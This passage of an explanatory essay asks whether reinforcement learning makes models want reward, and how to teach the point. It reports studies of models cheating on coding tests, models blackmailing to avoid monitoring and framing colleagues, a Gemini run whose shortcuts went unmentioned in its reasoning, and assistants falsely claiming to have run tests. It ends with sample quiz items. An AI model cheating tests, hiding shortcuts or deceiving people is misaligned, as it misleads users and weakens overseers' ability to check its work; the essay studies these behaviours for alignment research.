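| When it falsely claims to have run the tests | Whenever the job resembles those in training, even if the user can see that the claim is false | Mainly when it expects nobody to check |
| What happens if raters can see the commands and training continues | The false claim should become rare | This claim may stop, but the model may deceive people about things the raters still can't see |
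| What developers should do | Give raters better information and correct the scores | Look for the goal, change the training that produced it and keep some checks out of training |

Redwood Research suggests holding back some high-quality checks from training and using them only to evaluate the model. If the model has a goal that deception serves, training on every check may teach it to pass them all while it keeps the goal. If the deception came from raters' mistakes, developers can safely train on every good check, because correcting the scores fixes the problem. A bad result on the held-back checks would show that something was wrong, though it might not identify the motive.

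Rewriting the argument also changed Ringer's forecast. Ringer had read the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warnings about models "playing the training game" and thought this was certain to happen. After the rewrite, it seemed possible, but only if training first gave the model goals.

Developers can't always improve the grader's scoring. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that they can instead change the training instructions to match what the grader rewards, for example by telling the model to cheat if the grader rewards cheating.

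### The same reward with a different instruction

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this idea. The researchers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the finished model. In one experiment, they trained a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every example solution cheated by returning the value that the visible test expected. The researchers then checked the model's own solutions against that test and two hidden ones.

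When training prompts asked for cheating, models cheated less afterwards and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions without that request. With two of the four requests, the trained models solved more problems than the original model, although every training example was a cheat. These results are averages over five training runs. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so it wasn't enough for the training prompt to differ from the later prompt.

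Part of the explanation may be that a request leaves the model less to learn. In the two-answer network from earlier, the gradient for an answer's score is 1 minus its probability. If a request raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 90%, it lowers the gradient on an example of cheating from 0.9 to 0.1. In four other tests, requests that drew out more of the behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the requests also worked on the original Qwen model, even though none of them made it cheat, so this can't be the whole explanation.

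That study used supervised training, with no reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a version with reinforcement learning, which better tests what reward teaches. They trained a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. For some copies, they added a statement that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable here. They trained five copies under each condition.

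They then measured how badly the models behaved elsewhere. Another language model drew them into a variety of conversations and scored eight kinds of misconduct. Two further scenarios tested whether a model would use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it, and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The final score averaged these ten measures. Copies that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as copies that had never learned to cheat.

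The grader rewarded the same tricks in both groups, so the reward alone didn't determine what the models learned. This is consistent with the policy gradient formula, where the score multiplies the gradient for an action in a particular situation, and the instruction is part of that situation. The formula doesn't specify how far the change will spread to other situations. Rewarding a model for cheating in one situation doesn't necessarily make it cheat in general, just as a child who wins sweets by bluffing at cards doesn't usually start lying to teachers. Nor do models that receive equal rewards necessarily learn to seek reward equally.

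Jose and Stastny think the misconduct spreads because the model already associates cheating on tests with being a bad AI. They tried to remove this association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described such cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favored cheating, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A model's statements about cheating are evidently a poor guide to how rewarding it for cheating will change its behavior.

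Inoculation doesn't erase the unwanted lesson either. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, trained models on insecure code under the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. They behaved well by default, but telling them they were evil easily brought out the bad behavior, and telling them they wrote secure code brought out some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 in a similar way and found bad behavior even under some harmless instructions. The models seem to have learned to behave badly in certain situations, and developers may not know which ones.

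Not every attempt to reproduce the benefit of inoculation has succeeded. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models to cheat on programming problems. According to Jose and Stastny, these experiments showed no measurable benefit from inoculation. The models also showed little consistent misconduct for inoculation to prevent, with overall rates of only about 4% to 6% in the most misaligned models when the prompt described the tricks.

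### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

In October 2026 Google reported a case that sounds like a model learning to hide. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

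Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model wasn't becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause.

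On the incentive account, the model began to conceal its shortcuts because it learned that admitting them lowered its reward. But the updates alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose two of eight attempts take a shortcut and mention it, two take one silently, and four try to solve the problem properly and fail. Each silent shortcut scores 1, each open one scores 0.2 after a 0.8 penalty for the mention, and each failure scores 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.3 gives +0.7 for each silent shortcut, −0.1 for each open one and −0.3 for each failure. The update makes silent shortcuts more common and open ones less common, whether or not the model knows that anyone reads its reasoning.

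At the end of the run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, so if it was trying to conceal them, it usually failed.

Models can also leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning when no penalty targets mentioning them. When Golechha and colleagues added the common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, some models learned to cheat while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers suspect that these models had memorized the trick and no longer needed to reason about it. The drift penalty may also have contributed more directly, because a model can cheat by changing a few lines of code while keeping most of its reasoning close to the starting model's.

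To test whether a model wants to hide its shortcuts, researchers could change what it believes about who reads its reasoning. A model that wants to hide them should mention them more often when it believes nobody will read its reasoning. If training has only made certain words less likely, that belief should make little difference. Either way, developers should avoid penalizing the written reasoning, because they need it to notice the shortcuts.

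### Errors on both sides

As the section on selection explained, training for high scores doesn't by itself produce a model that wants them. People who treat reward maximization as certain by definition would have expected the CoinRun agent to find the moved coin, and would take Google's figures as proof of concealment. Developers who share this assumption may put all their effort into guarding the reward button and overlook an agent that has learned to run to the right.

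A network can act on beliefs about its grader without ever receiving a score, as DeepSeek v4 Pro did and as the late o3 checkpoints did when researchers changed those beliefs. It is therefore also a mistake to rule out reward-seeking because the network never sees its reward. Developers who do so have no reason to run such experiments. If their coding assistant falsely claims to have run the tests, they may correct the scores, see the false claims stop, and never check whether the assistant still makes them where raters can't see.

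## How the confusion might be taught away

A lesson about reward has to prevent two mistakes, because a student who stops believing that every model wants reward may start believing that none can. By the end, the student should be able to:

- explain why an update made an answer more common without mentioning what the model wanted
- work out what training does to a behavior that it never samples
- say what evidence would show that a particular trained model seeks reward

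Turner and Ringer have both suggested ways to break the habit of explaining training in terms of what the model wants. Their suggestions help, but each can also mislead.

### Replacing the word "reward"

Turner's 2022 essay replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to weaken the original word's associations. The trash robot's trainer then presses a cognition-updater button, and it is much less obvious why the robot would want to seize the button. One reader wrote that the blunt new name helped them understand the point after explanations full of technical terms had failed.

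Elsewhere Turner prefers the more familiar "reinforcement", and recommends calling a trained network a "policy" instead of an "agent". Turner compares calling a network an agent before anyone has examined it to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* quotes a similar complaint from an old memo, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, about programmers who name parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Such names describe what the programmer hopes the code will do, but readers can easily mistake them for descriptions of what it does.

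The new names also have faults. "Cognition-updater" suggests that the number always changes the network, but when eight attempts all score 1, the network learns nothing from them under GRPO. "Reinforcement" suggests strengthening, but in the earlier poem example, the plain replies each scored 0.5 and became less likely. Students also have to read papers that use the word "reward". Language models have learned the word too, so a student who avoids it will struggle to describe a model that reasons about its reward.

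An experiment in biology teaching gives another reason to doubt that better wording is enough. Pickett, Nielson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Reading Interventions on Student Understanding*, gave 64 advanced biology students short articles about antibiotic resistance. Before and after reading, the students said whether they agreed with the false, need-based explanation that individual bacteria develop mutations "in order to become resistant to an antibiotic and survive." Agreement stayed at 70% among the 20 students whose article used the language of purpose, and at 59% among the 17 whose article avoided it. Careful wording did not noticeably change a belief that many students already held, though an experiment with such small groups could have missed a modest effect.

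### Restating an argument

Ringer ends *Models Don't "Get Reward"* with an exercise for people reading arguments about AI. The reader looks for places where a model is described as "being rewarded" or acting to "get reward", restates the argument in terms of selection, then restates it again without the word "reward", and considers whether it has become more or less convincing.

"The coding model will learn to delete failing tests, because that gets it more reward" can be rewritten without the word "reward" as "If some attempts delete failing tests, and the grader scores those attempts higher, the updates will make deleting tests more common." The new sentence includes two conditions that were missing from the original. Developers can check both by looking through the attempts and their scores.

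The exercise works badly on a sentence like "The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty." Here "rewarded" describes what the model believed. A student might rewrite the sentence as "Training had made honest answers more likely," but that would lose the finding, which came from comparing two copies of the model with the same history of rewards but different beliefs about the grader.

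Students therefore need to learn that the exercise suits claims about how training changes a model. A claim about what a model believes or pursues may need the word "reward", and students should then ask what evidence supports the claim. Ringer's own essay omits that step when it rules out reward as a learned goal.

### Breeding the dogs that sit

Ringer's story about breeding the dogs that sit and killing the rest has two strengths. No dog gets a biscuit, so the dogs have no reward to want, and the breeder can't select for sitting until some dog sits.

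The story's main fault is that it represents one changing network as a population of dogs. None of the dogs learns anything, so a student could conclude that training tries out many finished networks and keeps the best. The story also has nothing that corresponds to the gradient, since a breeder has to wait for chance to produce a dog that sits better.

The story also explains training by comparing it to selection, which many people misunderstand. *Explaining "Why" Matters* (Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, 2026) reports that 59% of 127 elementary school teachers tested in the United States expressed a misconception about natural selection before their course began. Someone who thinks that species change because they need to could hear the story about the dogs and still make the same mistake about networks.

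A closer story would have only one dog. The trainer asks it to sit a hundred times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and then adjusts its brain to make it more likely to do what it did on the successful attempts and less likely to do what it did on the others. This is more far-fetched than breeding, but the variation is among one animal's attempts, as in network training.

### Working out one update by hand

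A student with a calculator can work through the earlier two-answer network in a few minutes. The calculation uses the probabilities of the answers, the reward, the baseline and the step size, and the student can see that none of these numbers represents a wish.

Students learn more by changing one number at a time. For example, they can raise the reward for an answer that the program didn't sample and see that the update stays the same. To check that students understand the calculation, a teacher can ask them to predict which way each probability will move before they work it out.

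The small example can mislead students about large networks. Its two numbers can't represent a grader, so a student may wrongly conclude that a network can't pursue anything because it is "only arithmetic". MuZero's planning is also arithmetic, and it chooses moves by the reward it predicts. The example also has only one question, so it can't show how an update for one situation affects others, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. Adding the unit that detects even numbers and using several questions would help with this.

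### What has worked in biology classes

Biology teachers have had some success correcting need-based explanations, even among young children. *Teaching natural selection in early elementary classrooms* (Brown, Ronfard and Kelemen, 2020) describes a study of 220 second and third graders in Massachusetts, taught by their own teachers. The classes read a picture book about piloses, imaginary insect-eating animals with trunks. When the climate becomes much hotter, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels. The few piloses with thin trunks get more food, live longer and have more young, and over many generations thin trunks become the most common.

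The children then acted this out. Each child received a pilose with a thin or a wide trunk. After the change in the weather, those with thin trunks had two offspring and those with wide trunks had one or none. The class counted both kinds in each generation and drew a graph.

After the lessons, 53% of the children could give a basic correct explanation of how an unfamiliar animal had changed, up from 2% before. The share who expressed any misconception fell from 85% to 23%, and the share who gave explicitly purpose-based explanations fell from 28% to 7%. Children who began with purpose-based ideas learned about as well as those who began with other misconceptions.

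The study had no control group, and the children took the second test within a few days of the first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The study also can't separate the book's effect from the game's. But Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers read the book to children one at a time, and the children could still apply what they had learned at least three months later.

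The book teaches the correct explanation and lets it displace the wrong one. A refutation text instead states the mistake, says it is wrong and gives the right explanation. Later in the same semester, Pickett and colleagues gave their students one of two such texts. Agreement with the statement about bacteria fell from 59% to 21% among students whose text explained why it is scientifically wrong, and from 60% to 7% among those whose text explained the intuitive reasoning behind the mistake.

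The students' own explanations did not improve in the same way. When asked to explain antibiotic resistance to a classmate, about half still used what the researchers call intuitive language, which includes talk of purpose and comparisons with people. So a student can learn to reject a false sentence and still use intuitive language when explaining the topic. Every student in this session read a refutation and had answered the same questions earlier in the semester, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in agreement the new texts caused.

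A larger body of evidence supports refutation. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies that compared refutation texts with other texts on the same scientific subject. Readers of the refutations scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on average on tests of accurate beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation does better than about 64% of readers of the other text. The seven studies that measured attitudes found no clear effect on them.

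Elgamal and colleagues tested whether explaining where a mistake comes from also helps. They randomly assigned the teachers to one of three online courses, all with an animated version of the book about piloses. The first course mentioned only that students often have wrong ideas. The second also included examples of purpose-based answers and corrected them. The third included the same corrections and about seven minutes on why people tend, from early childhood, to see purposes in nature.

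On 15 questions about finches and lizards, teachers who took the third course scored 1.67 points higher than those who took the first, after adjusting for starting scores. Those who took the second scored 0.80 points higher than the first group, which could be chance. The 0.87-point gap between the second and third courses could also be chance, so the trial doesn't show that explaining the source of a mistake works better than just correcting it. The third course was also longer, and the teachers took the test immediately afterwards.

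On an easier test that resembled the book, all three groups improved about equally, and the share of teachers with a misconception fell from 59% to 24%. The correct explanation may be enough for familiar examples, and the additional material may help mainly with unfamiliar ones. A lesson on reward could follow the same order by first explaining the training loop, then refuting the idea that the loop works because the model wants reward, and then explaining why that idea is tempting.

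### What may not carry over

The biology students could do well by rejecting every answer in which an animal changed because it needed to. The same habit would mislead them about AI, because some trained models do act on beliefs about their graders. A refutation text about reward should therefore reject the claim that a score changes a network because the network wants the score, while leaving open whether a particular network seeks reward.

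OpenEvo, an education project at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, argues against banning all purpose-based reasoning from students' explanations of evolution, because purposeful behavior plays a part in it. If some birds start looking for food in a new place, for example, different beaks may become useful. Students need to learn where purpose belongs in the explanation. Similarly, a model's motives can affect which attempts it makes, and therefore what training reinforces.

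Unlike bacteria, a chatbot may also tell a student that it wants a high score, so the teacher has to explain why such a statement is weak evidence. Biologists agree that bacteria don't mutate in order to survive, but AI researchers still disagree about what trained models pursue, so that part of the lesson will need regular revision.

### When the correction goes too far

Some readers have already drawn too strong a conclusion from Turner's essay. One wrote that talking as if reward were the optimization target is "technically incorrect", even for humans and other intelligences. gwern replied that this was wrong and that readers were taking "a grossly inflated belief" from the essay, because its claims cover only a narrow class of algorithms. The reader accepted the correction and concluded that reward is only sometimes the target.

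gwern was right about this reader, since an argument about policy gradients can't establish what all intelligent systems want. But gwern also asserted that humans and language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Claude cheats on tasks. That goes too far the other way, because the cheating alone doesn't reveal the motive.

Turner has described a different misreading. When language models began to cheat on programming tests, people asked whether this proved the essay wrong. Turner nearly conceded that it did, and drafted a post saying that some of the essay's predictions had failed, but then remembered what the essay had claimed. Turner replied that the cheating was specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

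If Turner can forget his own claim, students who remember only the title are likely to get it wrong. In the title, he states without qualification that reward is not the optimization target, but in the text he adds "in general" and limits the claim to what agents mainly value. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply, accepts Turner's claims as true and important but states them more narrowly. Its title is more helpful because it specifies who is aiming for reward.

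Students may be safer remembering a question than a slogan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion started by someone who had read both Turner and gwern, asks for proofs or experiments showing when a learning algorithm treats reward as its target. A student who remembers that question knows that the answer depends on the system.

### A trial of lessons about reward

One commenter told Turner that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner expected. A trial should therefore begin with a test of what the students already believe. It could then randomly assign them to three lessons of equal length:

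- The first explains the training loop and has students calculate several updates.
- The second covers the loop with fewer calculations, then states and refutes the idea that training works because the model wants reward.
- The third adds to the refutation a short account of the o3 experiments, as an example of models that do act on beliefs about a grader.

The students would take a test immediately and another three months later. The trial would need about 115 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance threshold. This assumes that refuting the mistake helps as much as it did on average in the studies Danielson and colleagues combined.

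Some questions should ask for explanations in the students' own words, since Pickett's students could reject a false statement without changing how they explained the subject. Markers shouldn't count every use of "wants" as a mistake, because it may be shorthand. Multiple-choice questions can draw on Brown and colleagues' list of wrong explanations for the giraffe's neck: giraffes needed to reach food, they tried to reach it, or Nature gave them longer necks to help them. The wrong options in the first question below follow the same pattern.

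1. A chatbot writes eight summaries of a report. Two use bullet points and score 1, and the other six score 0. After the update, the chatbot uses bullet points more often. Why? (a) It needed more reward. (b) It tried to find out what the grader liked. (c) The grader added bullet points to help it. (d) The program changed the weights to make the higher-scoring summaries more likely.

The answer is (d). The chatbot might also have been trying to please the grader, but nothing in the question shows this, and the update would work even if it wasn't.

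2. The same grader would have given 100 to a summary in verse, but none of the eight was in verse. What does that 100 do to the weights in this update?

   It does nothing. The chance of a summary in verse may still shift a little, because the update changes weights that also affect verse.

3. Researchers convince one copy of the trained chatbot that its grader prefers bullet points and users prefer paragraphs. They convince a second copy of the reverse. Each copy then writes in the style that it believes its grader prefers. Does the chatbot seek reward?

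The result is good evidence that the chatbot acts on its beliefs about the grader, at least when it writes summaries. This doesn't show whether the chatbot values reward for its own sake.

The test should also repeat the third question without the experiment, so that students know only that the chatbot now uses bullet points in nearly every summary. The right answer to this version is that we can't tell whether the chatbot seeks reward. Students who answer "yes" to both versions may still think that training with reward makes a model want it. Those who answer "no" to both have probably overcorrected.
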